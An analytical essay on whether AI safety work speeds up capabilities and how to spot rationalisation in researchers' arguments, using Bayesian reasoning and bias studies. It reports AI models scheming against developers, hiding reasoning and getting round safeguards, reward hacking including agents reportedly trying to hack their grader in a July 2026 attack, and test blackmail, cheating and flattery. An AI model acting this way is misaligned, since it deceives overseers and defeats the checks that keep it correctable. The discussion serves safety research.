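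The commenter on the decision theory dataset had heard the opposite from capabilities researchers, who said that training on one kind of task usually doesn't help much with others, at least at smaller scales. The commenter thought training in step-by-step reasoning and in following instructions were exceptions. They had also seen two older Claude models produce arguments about decision theory that treated 0 as greater than 1, and didn't recall similar blunders in other contexts. This is only one person's recollection, but it suggests that skill in mathematics didn't carry over to philosophy, and that a few examples might fix the problem without improving the mathematics.

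*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports a more careful experiment. The researchers trained Qwen 3.6-27B, a mid-sized open model, to predict an expert's ratings of critiques. Training on only a few hundred rated critiques closed about half the gap between the model's original performance and that of Claude Opus 4.8. In one test set, the model gave top marks to 29% of the worthless AI-written critiques before training and to none afterwards. The improvement remained when the researchers reworded the critiques, so the model hadn't just memorised their phrasing.

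The experiment supports the claim that a small amount of expert work can improve a neglected skill. But the trained model only judged arguments, and the researchers report no test of whether it became better at AI research. The method also doesn't satisfy the essayist's crux, that it have no wider use, because anyone with expert ratings in another field could do the same. The defenders' best answer is that companies already know this method well, so they learn nothing new from its use in philosophy.

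The index results hint that conceptual reasoning is partly separate from general capability. Claude Fable 5, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash were their companies' top models on many other tests, but not on this one. Ren and colleagues' method could measure how closely scores on the index correlate with general capability. A low correlation would help the defenders answer the charge that they are speeding up AI development, but it would make another objection more worrying.

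### The objection that grows if transfer is small

williawa (2026), in *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, argues that current AI systems are already somewhat misaligned, and that poor conceptual reasoning is a large part of what keeps them safe. A model that can't reason well about its own goals may never work out that they conflict with its developers' goals. If it could, it might begin scheming, which means secretly working against the developers while appearing to cooperate.

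This argument assumes nearly the opposite of what the essayist assumes about transfer. The essayist thinks conceptual reasoning is closely tied to general capability, so improving it speeds up everything. williawa thinks it is almost unrelated both to overall capability and to the abilities an AI would need to take over, so developers could get a lot of useful narrow work from powerful models that remain bad at philosophy. Both critics think the programme is a mistake, but evidence for one's argument tends to count against the other's.

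*Define, measure, and improve reasoning qualities* raises the general problem that the same reasoning that lets researchers speed up alignment also lets a misaligned AI take control. The programme's defenders agree that scheming is a more important downside than AI arriving earlier, but williawa quotes them as expecting conceptual reasoning "to accelerate AI safety more than it accelerates scheming".

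They argue in part that a company could get the conceptual skill it needs from a smaller model. A smaller model would be worse at hiding its reasoning and getting round safeguards, and the company could use the time it saved for testing. This works only if the company stops at the smaller model, and the same doubt applies to plans to win a lead and use it for safety. A company that keeps scaling until a fixed date would end up with a large model that is also better at scheming.

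The participants wrote down several questions whose answers bear on the dispute:

- Can anyone improve a narrow skill without a method that also improves others? The essayist called this a crux.
- Do companies already train the general skills so hard that outsiders make no difference? The commenter on the decision theory dataset relied mainly on this, and said that the choice to work on the project didn't depend much on how far training transfers.
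- Does better conceptual reasoning help safety research more than it helps scheming? This divides williawa from the defenders.
- Will a leading company hand over research at all, and will it use better reasoning to stop scaling sooner? One sympathetic account of the programme lists this among the ways the argument could fail.

The same commenter said that accidentally training models to find flaws in the schemes that keep AI under control would be a worse spillover than faster AI development. Companies don't deliberately train models to do this, so outsiders who did so by accident could have a large effect.

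### An experiment on transfer

A group with access to a strong model could test much of this. It would train one copy on expert-rated philosophical arguments and a second on the same amount of expert-rated material from an unrelated field, such as contract law. A third copy would get no extra training. The group would then test all three on new philosophical arguments, AI research tasks and finding flaws in control schemes. Results from the second copy would show how much of any improvement came from extra training in general rather than from philosophy. Repeating the test on larger models would show whether transfer grows with scale.

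Small effects would be hard to detect. If two copies each attempt 500 research tasks and succeed on about half, the difference between their success rates has an uncertainty of about ±6 percentage points from chance alone. Reducing this to ±1 point takes about 19,000 tasks per copy, though fewer would be needed if both copies attempted the same tasks. A group that found "no significant spillover" on 500 tasks could easily have missed a gain of three or four points.

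A clear result would probably do more to change the essayist's mind than the commenter's. To test the commenter's view, companies would have to record privately, before outsiders released any data, which skills they planned to train, and then let an auditor compare those plans with what they did. To test williawa's objection, researchers would have to deliberately give a model a hidden bad goal, improve one copy's conceptual reasoning, and see whether that copy schemes more often. These experiments would replace several guesses with measurements, though none would show how a company will behave when it has a lead.

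### If AI will soon do the research

If AI will soon do most alignment research, as the case for better AI researchers supposes, the work people do now may matter less, because AI would have produced the same results anyway.

*Claims about counterfactual value of interventions given AI assistance should be consistent* makes this point about research on s-risks (risks of suffering on an enormous scale). People who discount this research because aligned AI could do it later should also discount alignment research, since OpenAI's alignment team, for example, has planned to hand that over to AI too. One reader replied that they already discounted alignment research for this reason.

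The invented programme discussed earlier produced 600 researcher-months of alignment work. If AI systems later do the equivalent of 5,000 researcher-months every month, they could redo all of it in under four days. The programme's benefit would then depend on people needing the results before then, or on AI being unable to reproduce them.

Chen and colleagues provide some evidence that this is already happening for certain problems. They gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours each to devise methods for the same safety benchmarks, and the best automated methods beat theirs. Giving the AI agents human ideas to start from didn't improve the results. Eight hours is a short time for a research project, and the benchmarks made it immediately clear whether a method worked. The discount is probably large for human research of this kind and smaller for conceptual work that nobody can score.

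The s-risk essay also gives reasons for people to keep doing research themselves. They need practice to recognise good work when AI produces it, and their judgements may provide data for training AI. They may discover that alignment is so difficult that nobody should deploy the AI. If each generation of AI helps to align the next, mistakes in the first human contribution could persist. These reasons apply to s-risk research as well as alignment research, so they don't justify discounting only one of them. The essayist still thinks alignment research is more likely than s-risk research to make a difference, but by a smaller margin than people claim.

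The harm should be estimated under the same assumptions. If a safety project brings dangerous AI forward by two months without also bringing forward the AI systems that can do the research, it removes two months at the end, when those systems would be doing the most work. At 5,000 researcher-months a month, the loss is 10,000 researcher-months, compared with 1,000 in the original example. If the project brings both forward by two months, the loss is only ordinary human research time. A defender who expects AI to do the research therefore needs to say which of the two dates the project moves before using the original figure for either the benefit or the harm.

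## Which signs point to rationalisation, and how much does each prove?

Nobody can yet add up all the good and harm a research programme has done, so people who suspect rationalisation tend to look at how the programme's supporters argue. A reader of *What just happened?* told Ngo that he could show rationalisation in two ways. The first was to show that any clear-eyed estimate of the costs and benefits counts against the work. The second was to show that the arguments are so bad, or change so much over time, that rationalisation explains them better than an honest attempt to weigh things up. Ngo doesn't think anyone can do the first reliably, so he relies on the second. He complains that people hint at a counterfactual without specifying it and don't change their views when events give them reason to. The reader wasn't convinced that this was true of Christiano's essay on RLHF.

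### What one sign is worth

A sign is evidence of rationalisation only if rationalisers show it more often than sound reasoners do. Bayes' rule says how much it should change our minds:

odds after the sign = odds before × (share of rationalisers who show it ÷ share of sound reasoners who show it)

Statisticians call the fraction a likelihood ratio. Suppose we think a laboratory director is as likely as not to be rationalising, so the odds are 1 to 1. The director then gives a vague account of how the laboratory's work helps alignment. If 60% of rationalisers and 30% of sound reasoners would be this vague, the ratio is 2, and the odds become 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. If we had started with odds of 1 to 4, they would become 1 to 2, or 33%. A precise account would have counted in the director's favour, because 40% of rationalisers would give one, compared with 70% of sound reasoners. That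 ratio, 40 ÷ 70, turns even odds into 4 to 7, or 36%.

Nobody has measured these shares among AI researchers, so the numbers are guesses. Guessing is still useful because an accuser has to ask how often honest people do the same thing. Nearly everyone at an AI company draws a salary from it, whether they are rationalising or reasoning soundly, so the salary can't help us tell the two groups apart.

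The odds that the director is rationalising have surprisingly little effect on how far we should believe the director's claims. Suppose we thought, before the director spoke, that there was a 50% chance that rivals were only six months behind. Hearing the claim from a sound reasoner would raise this to 80%, while hearing it from a rationaliser would leave it at 50%. If the director is as likely to be rationalising as not, the chance is 65%. The vague answer lowers it to 60%. If we became certain that the director was rationalising, it would return to 50%.

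Bias can count against the claim itself. If a company has spent years looking for evidence that its work helps and can still offer only vague remarks, good evidence may be hard to find. But this depends on how hard the company looked, which outsiders seldom know.

### A benefit with no mechanism or size

People who chose a project for other reasons may never have worked out how it helps, so they say only that it is "good for alignment".

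Long chains of indirect benefit make rationalisation easier. Ngo suggests sorting research by its distance from the problem: type 1 work aims directly at the hard parts of alignment, type 2 aims to produce more type 1 work, and type 3 aims to produce more type 2. In Ngo's simplified history, Christiano's early theory was type 1, his work at OpenAI was type 2, and Amodei's scaling of language models was type 3, because larger models would help with research like Christiano's. Calling all of this alignment research hides how many steps remain. If each step has an even chance of succeeding, type 3 work has only a one-in-four chance of leading to any type 1 work.

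People can be vague for innocent reasons. Basic research often pays off in unforeseen ways, some details are confidential, and a guest with two minutes on a podcast will leave out the mechanism. So it helps to ask who will use the result, what they will do with it, and by when. Someone who has thought about this can usually give a rough answer in a sentence or two. A claimant who instead lists more possible benefits, all equally vague, gives stronger evidence of rationalisation.

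### Harm that anyone would have done

Habryka suspected RLHF researchers of calling their work irreplaceable when discussing its benefits and replaceable when discussing its harms. People can do this without noticing, because the benefits tend to come up in conversations with funders and the harms in conversations with critics.

It can also be true that the harm would have happened anyway but the benefit would not, as when five companies are developing the same commercial capability and only one small group is studying its dangers. A fair test is to ask who else would have produced the harm and the benefit, and when. Someone who can name three rivals who would have caused the harm, but has never considered who else might have produced the benefit, probably hasn't compared the two. Likewise, a critic who thinks any competent group could have done a company's safety research should be able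 to name one.

Ngo describes a related habit, which he calls a "bottleneck of the gaps", in which the limiting factor becomes whatever nobody in AI safety has decided to work on yet. Each overhang argument depends on some other input limiting progress later, but people have made the argument for algorithms, investment and public understanding of what AI can do. Ngo adds that safety advocates have worked on getting American visas for AI researchers, and that some people in AI governance are considering a Europe-wide AI project.

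These are mostly different people, and each could be right about their own input if the others had held back. The pattern is therefore better evidence about the field than about any one person in it. We could learn more about an individual by asking which input they want to keep slow. Someone who believes in overhangs should have an answer, since the overhang argument only works if something is left to slow progress later.

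### After a failed prediction

Ngo also complains that defenders of RLHF didn't change their views after ChatGPT. He says the original version of Christiano's essay, which appeared two months after the launch, didn't mention ChatGPT. That is a striking omission from an assessment of RLHF's effects. Still, Christiano discussed ChatGPT at length in the comments and explained why he gave RLHF little of the credit.

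Someone who rightly ignores weak evidence can easily look like someone who refuses to learn. Suppose a researcher is 80% confident (odds of 4 to 1) that a programme does more good than harm, and then something happens that seems to count against it.

| Chance of the event if the programme helps | Chance of the event if it harms | Confidence should fall from 80% to |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 77% |
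| 30% | 60% | 67% |
| 10% | 50% | 44% |

In the first row, the researcher should barely change their view, and an observer might see no change at all. In the last row, anyone who still talks as they did before has made a mistake. The observer can't tell from the event alone which row applies, because that depends on how likely the researcher thought the event was beforehand.

If nobody wrote that down, we can ask what the researcher would have said about the opposite result. If ChatGPT had attracted little interest, defenders of RLHF might well have cited this as proof that the method had little commercial value. If so, ChatGPT's success must count against them at least a little, because nobody can consistently treat one result as support and its opposite as irrelevant. The same applies to a critic who says that a disaster would prove the danger but a year without one proves nothing. That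 year may be only slight evidence, though, if the critic expected the disaster much later.

Several people in the discussion of Ngo's essay changed their minds in public. A commenter who strongly defended safety researchers' work on capabilities, and had once found the overhang argument "extremely convincing", conceded that recent events were reasonable evidence against it. Ngo moved the other way after learning that Yudkowsky, a severe critic of AI companies, had praised an early paper in the RLHF line of work. He said this shifted him somewhat from thinking the work had gone badly "in a predictable way" towards thinking it had been a reasonable bet that looks bad in hindsight. Another commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky was mainly pleased that the researchers had measured how the method breaks down when pushed too hard. Neither Ngo nor the first commenter gave up their main position. We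 should expect small changes like these from people who hold a view for several reasons and learn something about one of them.

### New reasons for the same conclusion

It is more suspicious when someone's reason fails completely and they keep the conclusion but give a new reason for it. The engineer in the first section would have switched arguments as soon as she learned that rivals were three years behind.

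Some commenters on Ngo's essay thought the AI safety community had done something similar. The community set out to advance alignment more than capability, but when many of its members ended up working on capabilities, they began to say that the benefit lay in having people who care about safety in powerful positions. One commenter called this shift an amber flag, more suspect than an ordinary change of cause because it would empower the community's own members. Another replied that the idea was old, because Soares's institute had long talked about acts by which a careful group could use powerful AI to secure the world, and Anthropic's founders had presumably always presented themselves as responsible people worth backing. But this commenter agreed that Anthropic had probably moved further in that direction over time.

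That exchange suggests checking whether the new reason was on record before the old one failed. If it was, the person probably held both. We can also check whether they became less confident. Someone who loses one of three good reasons may be right to carry on, but ought to be less sure. Marks told Ngo that the overhang arguments now look "bad or half-baked in retrospect", and he still works on alignment at Anthropic. He bases his case for the work mainly on making each generation of AI safe enough to help with the next, so losing the overhang argument weakens that case only a little. Carrying on would be suspicious if his case had rested on overhangs.

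Another possible sign of rationalisation is that someone drops a reason as soon as it becomes inconvenient. Ngo remembers Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, arguing in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress in algorithms would help by using up an overhang of computing power. Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums to build new chip factories, which would seem to make the overhang worse. Altman might have come to believe that demand would keep every chip busy, but we would expect someone who had sincerely relied on the argument to explain the change. Ngo concluded that Altman had been lying. The contradiction fits a lie or a rationalisation about equally well, so it can't show which it was.

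Ngo makes a similar charge about language models, but the case for it is weaker. Some researchers at DeepMind argued that language models were a safer route to powerful AI than reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Alignment researchers at all three leading companies then built large language models and added reinforcement learning to them. Ngo considers this significant evidence of insincerity. But a person can reasonably fear an agent that learns everything by trial and error much more than a language model that learns that way only in its last stage of training. To judge the charge, we would need to know which of the two the researchers had said they feared.

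### A stopping point that is always ahead

Many people who work on dangerous AI say they would stop if it became too dangerous. They may be sincere and still never conclude that it has become too dangerous.

Plan C, Alexander's fallback of winning a lead and using it to work on alignment, inherently has this difficulty because the careful companies are supposed to stop as late as they safely can. Suppose they intend to stop when a rival is three months behind. When they are due to stop, new information suggests that the rival is five months behind, so they continue development for two more months. Each such decision follows from the plan, and a company that badly wants to continue will find it easy to reach the same decision again. Alexander seems aware of this, as he lists among the plan's requirements making sure that the companies "will burn their lead when the time comes".

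A stopping condition that has never been triggered can still be sound, just as a smoke alarm can work in a house that has never caught fire. We can test the condition by asking which past event would have triggered it if the event had been somewhat worse. It also matters whether anyone relaxed the condition as it came closer to being met, as Anthropic did when it dropped its commitments to pause. Campaigners can instead set a condition that developers can never meet, for example by saying that development may resume once AI is "proven safe" without being able to describe a test that would prove it.

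### The best project for every goal

Another sign is what effective altruists call suspicious convergence, when someone already attached to an activity finds that it is also best by some quite different standard. A researcher who has always loved training large models may decide that this is the best way to advance science, make AI safe and keep ahead of China. Ngo says that Anthropic's staff sometimes explain their work in terms of alignment and at other times in terms of beating OpenAI or China.

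How surprising it should be that the best project for one goal is also the best for another depends on how closely the goals are related and how many projects there are to choose from. The table gives the chance of this happening, assuming that projects' scores on each goal follow a bell curve.

| Correlation between the goals | Two projects to choose from | Three projects to choose from |
|---|---|---|
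| 0 | 50% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 86% | 79% |

Unless two goals match perfectly, the chance that the same project is best for both keeps falling as the list of projects grows, and it falls faster if the project must also be best for a third. A researcher choosing among dozens of projects should therefore expect some conflict between loosely related goals. It would not be surprising, though, for a project to be best for one goal and pretty good for another.

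Enjoying the work is an ambiguous sign of rationalisation, because people tend to like what they are good at. A gifted engineer may do more for safety by building systems than by writing mediocre theory. The engineer's skill explains why building systems is their best choice, but doesn't show that it would be the best use of a new grant open to anyone.

One way to separate the two goals is to ask what the person would do differently if only one of them mattered. Marks does a version of this by asking himself how he would feel about his research being published. If he would be glad for every AI developer to have it, he probably isn't doing it just to keep Anthropic ahead. He admits that publishing less of it recently may be a bad sign. An answer like his is useful because it includes a test whose result could embarrass him.

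Some people also treat a missing emotion as a sign of rationalisation. One commenter on Ngo's essay argued that anybody who keeps the danger in mind will, at least at first, see turning down a well-paid capabilities job as the obvious choice. Someone who starts weighing up such a job without that reaction therefore seems to be looking for an excuse, though the commenter allowed that the obvious choice is sometimes wrong. This is weak evidence, because people differ in how much feeling they put into an argument, and someone announcing a new job can easily claim to have taken it reluctantly.

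### Counting several signs

If one sign makes the odds of rationalisation 2 to 1, five such signs make them 32 to 1 only if the signs are independent. This means that among rationalisers, and separately among sound reasoners, people who show one sign are no more likely to show another.

Suppose the laboratory director is vague about the benefit and also fails to say what would have happened without the laboratory. Each sign appears in 60 of every 100 rationalisers and 30 of every 100 sound reasoners. What the two signs prove together depends on how often they occur together:

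| How the two signs are related | Rationalisers who show both | Sound reasoners who show both | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36 | 9 | 4 |
| Often found together | 45 | 20 | 2.25 |
| Always found together | 60 | 30 | 2 |

Anyone would leave out both things in a short interview, or if a cautious lawyer checked every public statement. In such cases the second sign adds little or no evidence. Failing to update and finding new reasons are also closely linked, since people often avoid changing their minds by finding a new reason.

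Accusers can mislead themselves by searching too widely. If honest researchers have a 30% chance of showing each of six independent signs, they have an 88% chance of showing at least one. Anyone who goes through ten years of a person's essays and interviews will find something. A fair accuser would also say which signs were missing, because their absence lowers the odds of rationalisation.

### Motives that explain either answer

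Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. It is a mistake because, as the invented figures for the laboratory director show, discovering a bias removes some or all of the support that the director's word gave but doesn't change the other evidence. A buyer can reasonably trust a car salesman's estimates less than a stranger's, but would commit the fallacy by concluding from the salesman's bias that the car doesn't run.

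Guesses about motive are also weak because the same motive can often explain opposite statements. If the head of an AI company calls AI dangerous, critics can say this makes the product sound powerful and invites rules that keep out competitors. If the same person calls AI safe, critics can say this reassures customers and keeps regulators away. When the motive would explain both statements equally well, neither is evidence about whether it influenced the speaker.

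Both sides of the AI debate have made this kind of accusation. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, reports that after a resignation went viral, many social media users accused people who warn about AI of running a paid influence campaign. The aims they alleged ranged from promoting a left-wing agenda to entrenching the power of OpenAI and Anthropic. Johnston replies that the attacks come largely from industry insiders and political groups, who have "less-than-pure motivations" of their own. He also grants that many well-funded groups are trying to publicise warnings about AI, and that powerful interest groups deserve scepticism.

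Investigators can settle some of these accusations by tracing a payment or finding out whether a company planted an article. If one side turned out to have paid people to support it, we should stop treating the number of its supporters as a sign of public opinion. But even if both sides are right about each other's money, that doesn't change how dangerous AI is.

### The charges against people who warn of doom

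The same signs ought to work on critics of AI development. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) look for several of them in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, and their essay begins, "Our critics tell us that our work will destroy the world." They have a reason to want those critics to be wrong. But most of their essay is about the book's method rather than Yudkowsky and Soares's motives, so readers can check it.

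They first complain that the book is vague. The chapter that explains why AI would turn out badly contains an imaginary conversation of about 800 words between two aliens and over 1,400 words about a made-up company, but almost no research on real systems. That description is fair, though parables are a normal way to write for the general public. The book does offer a mechanism. Training rewards an AI for how it behaves, and many different inner goals could produce the same good behaviour until the AI becomes powerful enough to act on them. But the book offers little that anyone could test on today's models.

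In an online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of bad behaviour by real models, including blackmail in a test, cheating on programming tasks and flattery. They say we should expect such behaviour if AIs have "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues reply that people also blackmail, cheat and flatter, so the list fits "human drives" better. Both theories explain these cases after the fact, and human behaviour is so varied that it is hard to think of anything a theory of human drives would rule out. A reader of the essay added that the distinction may not matter much, since a superintelligent human with selfish aims would be dangerous too.

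Their most serious charge is a failure to update. They write that Yudkowsky and Soares anticipated neither language models nor how easy it would be to make such capable systems act friendly, and have since insisted that their theories were always compatible with the new evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that companies train chatbots to sound friendly, so they will do so whatever their goals are. Suppose their opponents would have given friendly chatbots a 95% chance. If Yudkowsky and Soares would have given 90% on their own theory, the evidence barely favours the opponents, and the two are right not to change their view. If they would have given 30%, they should have changed it a lot. Their writings from before 2020 would help show what they expected. Failing to predict something also counts against them less than predicting the opposite would. It is a reason to trust them less as forecasters,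 but only weak evidence that superintelligence would be safe.

Barnett and colleagues compare suspecting an AI of hidden goals to suspecting that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. Suspecting the colleague is unreasonable because we know a great deal about colleagues, and hardly any of them are poisoners. We have no similar record for superintelligent AI, and the dispute is about how far evidence from ordinary chatbots applies to it.

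Calling a theory unfalsifiable doesn't help much in choosing between two theories that currently make the same predictions. One reader of the essay argued that some dangers may appear only in very capable systems, and that when researchers do produce them in experiments, sceptics dismiss the set-up as artificial. If sceptics reject both the theory and every demonstration, their own position is unfalsifiable too. Barnett and colleagues expect AI to pass through a long middle period in which people can notice and correct problems, which is also a prediction about systems nobody has built.

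The agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 could have been a test of two rival theories. Barnett and colleagues had named reward hacking, in which an AI games the measure of its success, as one of the most plausible risks, and the agents did try to hack the program that graded them. Yudkowsky and Soares could point out that hundreds of agents had worked together towards an end their developers never intended. Because each side can fit the attack into its theory, a judge would want to know how likely each would have considered it in June, before it happened.

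### Did the fear come before the company?

In October 2026 Alexander called three popular explanations for why AI companies warn about their own products "clearly false": that the warnings are advertising, that they distract from smaller harms such as plagiarism, and that they are a bid for rules that would ban everyone but a few well-connected firms.

The best evidence that Amodei's fear is real is how early it appears in the record. In October 2013, when neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed and he had no job in the technology industry, he took part in a long recorded discussion of the risk from superintelligence. In a 2017 podcast, as an OpenAI employee, he said he hoped that the organisations building AI could be made to cooperate, because he feared an arms race. If his fear were marketing, we would expect it to start when he had something to sell. The early record is very unlikely if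 the fear is marketing and quite likely if it is real, so the likelihood ratio in favour of real fear is large. For the same reason, the record rules out the idea that he invented the danger to distract people from his company's other harms.

The dates are much weaker evidence against the third account. A person can have feared AI since 2013 and still, in 2026, favour the version of regulation that suits his own company. To test that, we would have to check whether any of the rules Anthropic asks for would hurt it more than its competitors.

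Alexander also points to people who gave something up. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, though this could have cost him $2 million. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about the dangers of AI. Sacrifices like these are good evidence that the people making them are sincere. They also show that experts can reach the same fears without a profit motive, so profit is less needed to explain anyone's fear.

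Alexander mentions in passing that Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried. LeCun had already been dismissing such fears for years before he founded that company, when he worked for Meta. If early statements show that Amodei didn't invent his alarm to benefit Anthropic, then by the same reasoning LeCun didn't invent his lack of worry to benefit his own company.

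Showing that Amodei is sincere rules out a lie, but not rationalisation about a different belief. Someone can fear AI for excellent reasons and then talk himself into believing he should be the one to build it. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin writes that it is natural to wonder whether people are "some kind of death cult" if they sincerely expect superintelligence to be able to destroy the world within a few years and still build it at full speed. That question becomes more pressing the more convincing Alexander's dates are.

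That would require knowing when and why Amodei stopped relying on cooperation. Alexander quotes a *New Yorker* report about Page Hedley, whom Amodei hired in 2017 to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley proposed a coalition of AI laboratories to prevent an arms race. As Hedley remembers it, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company would raise more money and win. If that is accurate, Amodei had evidence, well before he had a company of his own to defend, that cooperation was failing. That evidence gave him a good reason to leave OpenAI, but he would have needed a further reason to think one more competitor would make the race safer.

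## Which norms have been proposed, and do they work?

Much of the argument about Amodei's motives is guesswork about what he expected when he helped found Anthropic. In *What just happened?*, Ngo says that if Amodei had publicly discussed his intention for Anthropic not to advance capabilities, its employees and the wider field could have responded properly when it began to push the frontier. Amodei did say something like this on a podcast in 2022, but he didn't specify what would count as going back on it. Ngo would like people to state such things in advance. He and others have also proposed several other norms for judging whether a programme does more good than harm.

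### Seven proposals

- Write down the alternative world and put rough numbers on the effects. Tetlock and Belkin's criterion of clarity asks for the first half of this, and Christiano and Habryka attempted the second half for ChatGPT. Hendrycks and Mazeika designed a form called an X-Risk Sheet, which researchers can use to analyse how their own safety papers affect the risk of a permanent catastrophe. The norm guards against claimed benefits that have no mechanism or size.
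- Judge benefits and harms by the same standard. Habryka demanded this of people who worked on RLHF, and the LessWrong essay on differential acceleration demands it of people who teach AI philosophy. It guards against calling the harm replaceable and the benefit irreplaceable.
- Say beforehand, with dates, what would change your mind. Ngo wants people to publish their cruxes, then either admit when events prove them wrong or announce that their cruxes have changed. He prefers individuals to do this, because nobody in particular has to answer for a group statement. The norm guards against finding a new reason whenever an old one fails.
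- Disclose what you stand to gain, including friendships and reputation as well as money. Carlsmith did part of this on joining Anthropic. It guards against readers trusting an interested person's estimates too much.
- Have people without those stakes review the case. Christiano thought outside oversight was reasonable because people underestimate the risks of their own work.
- Keep several competing views developed. A participant in an online discussion of bias in alignment research recommends working on views that you currently reject, even if they conflict wildly with your own, because some views are hard to judge until somebody has developed them. This guards against settling too early on a comfortable one.
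- Follow a simple rule against risky work unless the case for an exception is strong. It guards against clever arguments that make every project look like an exception.

Ngo's version of the last norm is to choose as if you were deciding for many people besides yourself, because others may copy you or independently reason the same way. He also thinks underestimating your influence is worse than overestimating it, because when you underestimate it, your actions matter much more than you thought. Someone who followed this rule would be less likely to join a race "because we're the good guys", and would avoid research that helps a little if one team does it but does harm if twenty do. Ngo calls the rule blunt, particularly for people in unusual positions, but suggests applying it too often rather than too rarely.

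### Imagining the opposite result

Experiments lend some support to the norm of equal standards. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, ran two experiments with 150 participants in all to test whether people become less biased if they think about how things might be the other way round. Participants judged new evidence on a social issue in one experiment and checked a first impression of someone's personality in the other. Asking people to consider the opposite reduced bias more than asking them to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

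*How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, a 2024 review, calls this method widely successful. It describes one prompt that asked people whether they would have thought as highly of a study if it had reached the opposite conclusion. The engineer with the job offer could ask herself a similar question about her six-month figure. But in one experiment the review describes, thinking of an alternative explanation helped only when people found it plausible. So she may gain little from the exercise if she can't seriously imagine her new employer doing harm.

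The effect can also be small. *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* tested the method on people who rated a supplier after seeing a high starting figure. Considering the opposite lowered their stated chance of using the supplier again from 74% to 68%, or about 0.3 standard deviations, but had no detectable effect on their rating of its service.

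*What happened and what proves you wrong?* (Lenz, Zohrevand and colleagues, 2026) reports a more worrying result. In the experiment, 293 current and future German police officers assessed a case based on the wrongful conviction of a Dutch man for attacking two children in a park. They then learned that the man could have been in the park for at most seven minutes of the period in which the crime took place. Some officers listed ways this new evidence supported their first assessment, while others listed ways it contradicted that assessment. Those who looked for contradictions proposed more next steps that might prove them wrong, but they rated the man just as likely to be guilty as the other group did.

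There may have been little bias to remove. In a small pilot, people who had read only the incriminating material rated the man's guilt at 51 out of 100 on average and an unknown attacker's at 41, a gap that could be due to chance. Planning better checks is valuable if somebody carries them out, so an alignment team that has listed the ways it could be wrong about its rivals still has to find out whether it is.

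People can also be wrong about whether their own views have changed. In the 1979 experiment on capital punishment, supporters and opponents said that reading mixed evidence had strengthened their opinions. *I Am Right, You Are Wrong* points out that the researchers relied on these reports and did not measure participants' opinions afterwards. Later studies that measured them found no polarisation, and if anything the two sides moved slightly closer. Researchers therefore have good reason to write down a dated estimate rather than rely on their memory of how confident they were.

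### Whom people expect to answer to

Kunda reported that having to justify a judgement reduces bias only if people know they will have to do so before they see the evidence. The audience also matters. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people for their thoughts on four political issues, including capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some participants expected to remain anonymous, while others expected to explain their opinions to another participant, who was a liberal, a conservative or someone whose opinions they didn't know. Some wrote down their thoughts before taking a position, and others afterwards.

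Two coders scored the thoughts for complexity on a scale from 1 to 7. A person who saw only one side of an issue scored 1, and a person who saw two sides without connecting them scored 3.

| Whom participants expected to answer to | Average score, thoughts written before taking a position | Average score, thoughts written after taking a position |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone of unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
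| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Expecting to justify their views to an audience whose opinions they didn't know made people think in more complex ways, but only if they hadn't yet taken a position. People who had already taken a position thought more simply when they expected to justify it, and concentrated on reasons they were right. People who knew the audience's views in advance, and had time to think first, shifted their own position towards those views. More complex thinking isn't necessarily more accurate, though, and even the highest average complexity score was only about 2 out of 7.

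Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research and found that accountability can reduce bias, increase it or make no difference. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that most forms of accountability don't improve judgement. It helps only if people respect their audience, don't know its views and don't feel pressure to justify what they have already said or done. Such audiences may be rare at work. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting of advertising agency staff, in which accountability could lead them to stress the information most acceptable to the people they answered to, whether or not it was the most accurate.

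Having an AI company's own executives review a programme after the team has been hired is about the worst arrangement, because everyone knows what the executives hope to hear and the team already has a position to defend. A campaigner who writes for supporters is no better off. It would be better to tell a team, before it forms a view, that it will have to explain its reasoning to well-informed people who haven't said what they think.

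These results also suggest a problem with publishing cruxes. A researcher who publicly announces "I expect this programme to help" may spend the next two years defending that position. But in the experiment, people who took a position and expected to remain anonymous thought roughly as carefully as other anonymous participants. So a researcher could publish the test and its date but keep the prediction sealed until that date.

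### Reviewers with views of their own

After the wrongful conviction for the attack in the park, the Dutch police began using a devil's advocate, an investigator from outside the team who checks whether its conclusions follow from the evidence. Lenz and colleagues report that the practice can encourage critical thinking, but that its effects are subtle and depend heavily on how open the team's leaders are to criticism.

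Outside reviewers have stakes and opinions too. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists about their willingness to work on cases that could end in a death sentence. Strong opponents of the death penalty were more willing to work for the defence, but also more likely to refuse all such cases. Strong supporters were more willing to take these cases from anyone. The experts who end up in court may therefore favour the death penalty more than their profession does, even if nobody has tried to influence them. Something similar could happen if people who consider frontier AI companies indefensible refuse to review their programmes.

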